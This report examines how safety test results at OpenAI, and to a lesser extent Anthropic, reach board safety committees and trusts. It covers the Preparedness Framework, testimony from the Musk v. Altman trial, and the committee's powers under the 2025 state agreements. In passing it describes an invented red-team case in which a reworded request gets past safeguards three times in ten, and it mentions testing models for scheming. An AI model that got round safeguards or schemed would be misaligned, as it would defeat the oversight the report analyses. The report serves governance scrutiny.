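# What board safety committees and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic see of safety test results, and what they do with them

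## What are these bodies, and what are they supposed to be shown?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are American companies that develop large AI models. Before they launch a new model, their staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The people who run the tests and the people who want to sell the model work for the same chief executive. Each company also has a body above the chief executive with some responsibility for safety. At OpenAI this is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. At Anthropic it is the board of directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its members. What these directors and trustees can do about a dangerous model depends on what they hear about it and when.

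### Boards, committees and trusts

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a corporation. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, votes on the largest decisions, and leaves daily operations to managers. Directors act together by vote, so a single director can ask questions but cannot give orders to the staff.

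A board committee is a group of directors who do part of the board's work in more depth than the whole board could. Most large companies have an audit committee, which reviews the accounts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does a similar job for safety tests. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Nonprofits have no shareholders. Their directors must serve the organization's stated mission, and a state attorney general can go to court if they stray from it.

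The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' interests. Anthropic is also a PBC. This structure makes it clearer that directors may legally turn down profit for the sake of the public, but it does not require them to put safety first or to look at test results.

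In a trust, trustees hold property or a power for a purpose other than their own gain. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, and their main power is to elect a majority of its board. They are therefore one step further from test results than the directors, who oversee the company's managers.

Directors differ from managers mostly in what they see. A manager works at the company full time and can walk over to the person who ran the test. A director usually has another job, meets with the company at intervals, and learns what managers bring to the meeting or what the director asks for. But the board can dismiss the chief executive, which managers cannot do. An outside adviser has neither the manager's access nor the director's vote, and the company is free to ignore the advice. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI set up an *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*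 to guide how it reviews and announces mathematical results from its models.

### From the tester's desk to the launch

Many AI developers have published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features these policies share, including the timing of tests, the conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing dangerous capabilities, is detailed enough to follow a single result through it. The example below follows an invented result through OpenAI's actual steps.

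A tester runs a capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, especially something dangerous. The new model tries to break into twenty simulated company networks without human help and succeeds with fourteen, up from four for its predecessor. The tester uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the most powerful settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats any such score as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways of drawing out the model's abilities.

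A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and both concern what it calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and has committed to halt further development until it has specified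 them.

Somebody has to judge whether a score of fourteen networks out of twenty means the model has crossed the threshold. The testers report the score, along with anything that might affect its interpretation, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI staff who review test results and advise management. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, which may include outside experts.

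Suppose the group decides the model is High. It then considers the safeguards. Much of the evidence about them comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave or get past its protections. In the invented case, the red team finds a way of wording requests that gets forbidden help in three attempts out of ten. That finding goes into a Safeguards Report, along with the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. In this case, it proposes selling the model only to vetted customers until engineers have fixed the weakness. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for limiting catastrophic risk, has close counterparts to both reports, and OpenAI acknowledges the parallel in a footnote.

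The recommendation now goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision on whether to launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation. In the example, the chief executive could accept the restricted launch or overrule the group and sell to everyone.

OpenAI's description mentions the board only after this. The company promises the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can review decisions and require reports from management. The full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI does not say in the framework that the committee receives the Capabilities Report itself or must finish its review before launch. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee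 on the safety evaluations for major releases. So unless the directors asked for the underlying reports, they would probably hear about the fourteen networks and the three successful attempts from the executives whose decision they were reviewing.

The company then launches the model and publishes a system card, the public report on a model's tests and safeguards, so readers learn of the fourteen networks on about the day the model goes on sale. OpenAI also promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, to publish details of the assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. For major launches, the Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of the testing and its reasons for deploying, though OpenAI may redact or summarise. The list of what it will publish does not include the committee's view.

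In practice, a test result can lead to action faster than this sequence suggests, and well before any launch. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI described tests over the previous few days on an unreleased model called Astra. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical designation, the first for any OpenAI model. The August announcement does not mention the board or its committee, and it identifies whoever reached the conclusion only as "we".

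The steps may soon change. OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Notice, approval and timing

If the committee in the invented case had only a right to notice, meaning a right to be told of a decision, an email from the chief executive about the restricted launch would satisfy it. If it had a right of approval, it could stop the launch, which would have to wait for a vote. The power to reverse a decision, which OpenAI's framework reserves to the board, lies between the two. If the board does nothing, a launch that needs its approval is blocked, but a launch it can only reverse goes ahead.

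Timing matters for the same reason. Directors who learn of the red team's finding the day before launch can ask for a fix first. If they learn of it a week after launch, they can still restrict or withdraw the product, but they cannot undo what customers have already done with it. A report that a board "reviewed" a model's safety tests is therefore of little use unless it gives the date of the review.

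It also matters whether the deadline is a model's release or its internal deployment. Release means making the model available to customers. Internal deployment means that the company uses the model on its own systems, often to write code or do research, before releasing it or without ever doing so. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its Preparedness Framework already covers some internal use. The framework applies to AI agents that only employees use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems, and it requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model rated High in cybersecurity before large-scale internal use. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was treating research, internal deployment and external deployment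 as separate stages, each with its own protections.

Outside testing has not always come before internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked developers whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One said that the tests for hacking ability, scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) came before, while another said that the external tests came after. A committee that hears about tests only as a release approaches could learn of a dangerous ability after employees have used the model for months.

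Finally, a board can slow a launch without voting on it. Suppose a director in the invented case asks whether the red team's wording also works in other languages, and the staff need four days to find out. The launch slips by four days, but there is no formal veto to record. Outsiders can't tell that delay from one caused by a software bug. Both the lack of a known veto and a late launch are therefore weak evidence about whether a board had any influence.

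### What outsiders can know

The best evidence of what these bodies saw and did would be their meeting minutes and the briefing papers their members received. These are not public at either company, so outsiders have to rely on other sources, which vary in reliability.

Company documents, such as safety frameworks, system cards and announcements, are good evidence of what a company has promised, but weaker evidence of what happened. For instance, OpenAI stated in its 2024 update that the committee had reviewed the results of safety evaluations of o1, a model the company was then launching. This statement comes from the company under review and doesn't include what the directors asked or concluded.

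Sworn testimony carries more weight, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and a hostile lawyer can press for detail. But it covers only what the lawsuit is about and often relies on memory. Securities filings are documents a company must give regulators when it offers shares to the public. A company that misleads investors in them can face heavy liability, so a filing's description of a board's powers deserves some trust. These filings usually describe the powers but seldom how often anyone has used them.

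Press reports can cover events that no company would announce, but they often rely on anonymous sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied the report the next day and said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agreed that separate senior people were responsible for biological and cyber risk, but they disagreed on whether the team still existed.

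Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A month later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee as parties to a dispute. They also addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because they said all three bodies were responsible for safety oversight. They mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo" and said that nobody had raised the allegation with them, but they did not describe the memo's contents.

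## Why did OpenAI set up its safety committee, and what can the committee do?

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after a dispute over whether directors could rely on what the chief executive, Sam Altman, told them. The board of the OpenAI nonprofit had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to quit. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board. Some of the complaints against Altman concerned safety reviews of new models. By several insiders' accounts, directors had not heard that one review was skipped and had been told, wrongly, that another had gone well.

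### What the earlier board heard

Most of the sworn evidence about those years comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the company's restructuring, and the removal of both men from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

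Toner testified by video that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media rather than from the company's leaders, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She presented this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she had told the same story in an interview two years earlier, when she was not under oath. The episode bears on test results only indirectly, because a director who doesn't know a product is about to launch can't ask how it did in testing.

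Other complaints concern GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor at the time, had a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models and features before release. The panel was part of the business, not a board of directors. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

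Microsoft had also tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. By the same account, Altman did not tell the directors, which is the only complaint against him in this case. One independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, Windows Central reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Both GPT-4 stories come from insiders who spoke to reporters, so they are weaker evidence than Toner's testimony about ChatGPT.

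Mira Murati testified about another review, from her time as OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. Schizer was giving an opinion on how boards should behave, so his answer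 is not evidence that Altman made the false statement.

In more general testimony, McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the directors. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati, who was in OpenAI's management, similarly testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

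Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, worked there during the events of 2023. She told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products, and that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley did not have "the same kind of safety experience". She left after OpenAI dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of highly capable AI. Her testimony is better evidence of how OpenAI's priorities changed than of what any director saw.

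These witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, as Fortune (2026) noted, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of the story to show the jury. Altman was also defending himself, with his job at stake.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and put the dispute down to misunderstandings he regretted, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Under cross-examination he spoke of a "breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion" with the directors. When Molo said that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". These answers are more about his intentions than about the particular reviews.

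OpenAI's lawyers mostly attacked Musk's motives, arguing that he was bitter about OpenAI's success and wanted to damage a competitor of his own AI company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They also called Zico Kolter, the professor who now chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he had no first-hand knowledge of the GPT-4 episodes.

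On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the missed deadline settled the case, the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors. The testimony was given under oath, but no judge or jury has ruled on whether it is true.

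If the former directors are right, the old board had plenty of legal power, which it used to dismiss the chief executive, but it had no reliable way to learn what the reviewers had decided without depending on Altman's word. A right to block launches would not have helped the directors much if they believed that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements.

### From advice to oversight

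At first, the committee could only give advice. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May, two weeks after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling future AI systems. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model and called for "a robust debate at this important moment". It did not mention the resignations or the dispute with the old board.

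The committee's job was to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and improving OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor chaired both the board and the committee, and the other directors on the committee were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

The committee also included OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. This gave the committee the people who knew most about the tests, but it also meant that managers were reviewing safety processes they ran themselves, alongside the chief executive they worked for. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

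Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee on 8 August. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, it still described the committee's role as making recommendations and still listed Altman as a member.

On 16 September 2024, after the 90-day review had ended and the full board had considered the results, OpenAI said the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee". Kolter became chair, and the announcement named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed. The committee would also approve a new framework setting out what a model had to achieve before launch.

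A single sentence set out the committee's power over launches. The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches, with the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release alone, or that they must act together. If they must act together, Altman would still vote on any delay as a member of the full board, even though he would no longer sit on the committee.

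The board had authorized the change the day before, 15 September, by unanimous written consent, meaning that every director signed the resolution instead of voting at a meeting. All the directors, including Altman, therefore agreed to the committee's powers. The resolution presumably settles which reading is right, but OpenAI has not published it.

### The agreements with two states

The committee might have lost its role in the restructuring that followed. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, with a separate nonprofit for philanthropy. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who had campaigned against the plan, said that nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

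The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could object because the law requires them to supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review that October and hired an investment bank to help. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

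After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It signed a memorandum with California dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a matching statement the next day. These restructuring agreements contain about 20 commitments. Most of those about the safety committee are in four consecutive paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

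Under paragraph 8, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC may consider only the mission when dealing with safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers everything the committee's members do in that role. OpenAI had to write it into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that limits its directors' powers.

This rule is stricter than the balancing that the law usually requires of a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) directors. Suppose the committee wanted to delay the invented model from the previous section, which broke into fourteen of twenty simulated networks, by a month. A PBC director could not object that a rival would sign up OpenAI's customers in the meantime, but could object that the delay would keep a useful tool from hospitals, because that objection concerns benefit to humanity. The rule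 keeps directors from considering shareholders' money in these decisions, but it does not settle how they should weigh the dangers of a launch against its benefits.

What the committee can do also depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a review of OpenAI's compliance that the company has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The coalition asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. That contract could count as a sale, a security matter or both. If OpenAI treats it only as a sale, neither the mission-only rule nor the committee's powers would apply.

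Paragraph 9 places the committee in the nonprofit rather than the PBC, and confirms the authority it received in September 2024. This authority covers safety practices in both "model development and deployment", so it applies before a model is ready for release. The nonprofit and the PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over PBC actions related to safety and security.

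A contract was necessary because the nonprofit and the PBC are now separate corporations. A committee of one corporation's board can't normally give orders to another corporation, even one that the first controls. Without the contract, the nonprofit's main way of stopping a dangerous launch would have been to replace the PBC's directors, a drastic step for a disagreement over one model.

If the committee has an approval right, a launch within its scope should wait for its agreement. But under the memorandum, the right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and outsiders don't know what that practice was. The right is strong if the committee used to vote on every major model before launch, but it may be much weaker if the committee only heard a briefing and raised any objections it had.

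Paragraph 10 requires the chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. It names Kolter as the first chair under the new structure. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, without a vote. He must also receive all the information that the PBC's board regularly gets, and anything else its directors receive about AI safety and security.

This would have solved part of the old board's problem. If Altman tells the PBC's directors about a launch, Kolter must be told too. But he has a right only to information those directors have received. He has no right to a test result that managers never show them, or to information about an unapproved test like the one in India if nobody mentioned it at a board meeting.

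Under Paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards and can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model's risks fall within the limits that the company's own rules set for release. In the invented case, the committee could block the model even if the staff and the chief executive all agreed that it met those rules. It would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule or misread a test.

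This paragraph does not include the words "along with the full board", so it appears to let the committee act alone. But it refers to *releases*, and many of the risks now arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The committee might be able to stop such work through its approval right, or by requiring a mitigation measure short of a halt, but the memorandum is unclear on this.

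It is also unclear how much of this was new. Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, which implies that it could already halt releases before the restructuring. Kolter told the Associated Press a few days later that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The contract and the duties to the attorneys general do seem new, and they make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly.

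In the same interview, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but paragraph 11 of the memorandum lets it *require* them. He also used the word "requested" under oath in May 2026, when he said the committee had formally requested two delays. Perhaps he was only being polite about a power that nobody at the company would defy. The difference between a request and an order would matter only if managers refused.

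Kolter also took a broad view of the committee's subject, mentioning weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and chatbots' effects on people's mental health. If OpenAI's lawyers read "safety and security" as broadly as he does, the committee's authority would cover nearly all major product launches.

### Help, enforcement and gaps

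Paragraph 13 of the memorandum could also be useful to the committee. It requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the access it reasonably needs to models, research and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Directors who doubted a test result could therefore ask for engineers to run the test again, and the PBC would have trouble refusing. However, the nonprofit may not have enough staff to make use of this access.

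If the PBC launched a model over the committee's objection, the nonprofit could try to enforce the contract or remove the PBC's directors. Nearly all the people who would decide this sit on both boards. The attorney general of California could also go to court, since disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum alone, because ending it takes both sides' written consent.

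The attorney general has less control over changes to the committee itself. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and must promptly hand over the approval contract and any material amendments. An attorney general who disliked a change could complain, threaten a lawsuit or argue that OpenAI had broken another term, but could not veto it.

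The memorandum also requires senior people from the PBC to be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. It sets no such schedule for the Safety and Security Committee, though the attorney general may ask to see its members.

The biggest gap is that none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires managers to send the committee a particular test report or give it a minimum number of days before a launch. The committee has broad power to act on safety findings, but its right to receive them depends on the chair's access to the PBC's board, on documents that OpenAI has not published, and on what the committee's members think to ask for.

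### The unpublished texts

OpenAI has not published the board resolution of September 2024 or the approval contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and it is impossible to know exactly what the committee can do without reading both. The resolution should show whether the committee can act without the full board. The contract should show which actions need approval and what happens if the PBC goes ahead without it. The memorandum also does not specify how many committee members must agree to halt a release.

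The Support and Services Agreement, which sets out the help the nonprofit can demand, is also unpublished. So are the details of OpenAI's conflict of interest policy. The attorney general of California should have a copy of the approval contract, but the memorandum does not require either side to make it public.

This limits what anyone can say about OpenAI's compliance. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain rated the promise of an approval right "presumed compliant" because OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force. It rated the power to halt releases "compliant" based on Kolter's testimony about delays. It rated the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant". The coalition accepted that the rule was in the PBC's charter but doubted, after that summer's security failures, that the company was following it. These are critics' judgments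 based on public information, and a reader with the two missing documents might reach different ones.

The coalition also noticed that OpenAI had not updated its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to reflect the agreements. The framework still did not mention that the committee can require mitigations or stop a deployment.

OpenAI may also sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, and under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board decides whether ever to give them up.

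### Who sits on the committee now

In November 2025, O'Brien described a four-person panel chaired by Kolter and including Nakasone. This fits the September 2024 list, where the other two members were D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Of the four, only D'Angelo was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

Paul Christiano joined the committee and the nonprofit's board at the same time, in September 2026. The committee now has five members if none of the other four has left. His appointment met OpenAI's one-year deadline under the memorandum to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It came about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements. Of the nonprofit's 11 directors, only he and Kolter are not also on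 the PBC's board.

Christiano can therefore judge a launch without owing any duty to the PBC's shareholders, but he does not receive the papers that go to the PBC's directors. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman get those papers as members of that board, and Kolter gets them under paragraph 10. The memorandum gives observation rights only to the chair, so Christiano has to rely on what the committee receives or what its other members pass on to him.

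## What does OpenAI's committee see before a launch, and when?

OpenAI's leaders have promised to brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests of major new models, but they have not said how long before a launch the briefing will happen. Before it does, a test result may pass through two staff reports, an advisory group and the chief executive, and at each step someone decides what to pass on.

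### From test scores to a recommendation

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, staff write an account of how the capability could lead to mass harm, called a threat model, and base the High and Critical thresholds on it. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff panel that advises management, approves the threat models. The group therefore judges new models by standards it has approved, and the framework gives the committee no part in setting them.

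The process covers only launches that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model planned for release and major changes to old ones, such as publishing their weights. A smaller model derived from one below the High threshold usually needs no new safety measures. The advisory group settles doubtful cases, and if it decides that a launch falls outside the framework, the committee may have no new report to request.

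OpenAI does not say which team must run the tests or write the reports. Every covered model undergoes automated tests, and the results go into the Capabilities Report. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, are optional, and the advisory group can ask for them after reading that report. A director who saw only the first version of the report might therefore see little beyond automated scores.

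For each safeguard in the Safeguards Report, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a passing score. They must also list notable limitations in their information, which is probably the most useful part for a director with an hour to read. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards, so much of the evidence may come from tests on earlier models.

The advisory group then considers whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, taking into account what other companies have already released. If a competitor launches a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. A committee told only that the safeguards were "sufficient" would not know whether the group had relied on this exception. The group also tries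 to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation then goes to the chief executive for a decision. In an emergency, the group fast-tracks the report and its chair works with management on an immediate response. The framework does not require anyone to call the board committee's chair.

### What "briefed", "oversight" and "review" give the committee

OpenAI has described the committee's role in several ways, not all of which give it the same rights. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the committee will be "briefed by company leadership" on safety evaluations for major releases. A briefing lets directors ask questions but gives them no right to the underlying reports. OpenAI did not define "major".

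In the same announcement, OpenAI said the committee and the full board would continue to "receive regular reports" on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. This is a better promise, because people can later check a written report against what happened. But "regular" could mean monthly or yearly, and a report on a fixed schedule could easily come too late for a launch. OpenAI also promised "regular engagement" with its safety and security teams. That could matter more than the reports, since it would let directors hear from people other than the executives whose decisions they oversee.

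The committee's "oversight" of releases does not by itself entitle it to receive a document or cast a vote. In 2024, that oversight came with the power to delay a release "along with the full board". In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases" and can delay them, but did not mention the full board. This may be a shorter summary of the same rule.

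The Preparedness Framework says the committee "can review decisions". This wording implies that a review would come after the chief executive had decided, though possibly still before launch, and that the directors could choose not to review anything. OpenAI also promises them "visibility into processes", which is weaker still, since a director could learn exactly how OpenAI tests its models without seeing any results.

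The committee's most useful power is to require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership. It could presumably demand both staff reports in full. These documents should exist, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Ordinary employees may also ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Directors can demand more than employees, but they have to know there is something to ask about.

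Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence of when the committee reviews a model. In a passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, he said the committee had often asked for information or more data "prior to final review", and that this had delayed models. So the committee did a final review of at least some models, and saw material early enough to affect the launch date. His testimony does not establish that every launch had such a review, or how many days the directors had.

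### The o1 review

The first documented review was of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the September 2024 announcement, OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. Reviewing the criteria is useful because a model can pass every test if the pass marks are low enough. OpenAI said the full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

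OpenAI did not say when the review took place. It had released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September, four days before the announcement, and the board did not approve the committee's new powers until 15 September. A review before the launch was therefore probably done by the old advisory committee, which still included Altman and some of the managers responsible for the tests. If the independent committee did the review, it did so after customers already had the model. The review shows that safety results reached directors around the time of a launch, but not that the directors could have stopped the launch.

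### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its account of how it meets Californian and European rules on AI. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework, which still applies alongside the new one, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
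|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models covered | Planned releases, some internal agents, and some models still in development | Mainly models released to customers, with some internal uses |
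| Highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it decides a launch warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Committee's stated role | Can review decisions and require reports | Sees material changes to the framework |

Not For Private Gain called the newer framework "watered-down", partly because it has no commitment to halt development and makes outside testing more optional. Those two criticisms are fair. But the newer framework also covers much smaller disasters, and it includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older one. OpenAI also faces penalties under Californian law if it breaks the newer framework. The older framework requires more of OpenAI in several areas, but a public authority can more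 easily enforce the restructuring agreements and the newer framework.

The newer framework adds little for the committee. Managers must present the committee with material updates "for oversight", but OpenAI does not promise in the framework to show it the results for any particular model. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for decisions about launches. It also gives the directors of an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of these risks for European purposes, and they see the material updates too.

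The committee may also have less say over the rules than it once did. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a new, unified safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group recommends changes and management decides on them. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI's lawyers run the process and the committee sees the result. OpenAI has not said whether either is the framework it promised in 2024. The committee's unpublished contract with the company may still require the committee to approve changes, but neither framework mentions this.

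### Who prepares the briefings now

Responsibility for the reports behind the briefings may have changed shortly before OpenAI's most dangerous launch so far. OpenAI denies that it closed its Preparedness team at the end of July, but says that separate leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risk now report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Managers who had followed earlier models through the process were also no longer in the same jobs when Astra's results arrived. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July, when OpenAI moved its safety work back under research.

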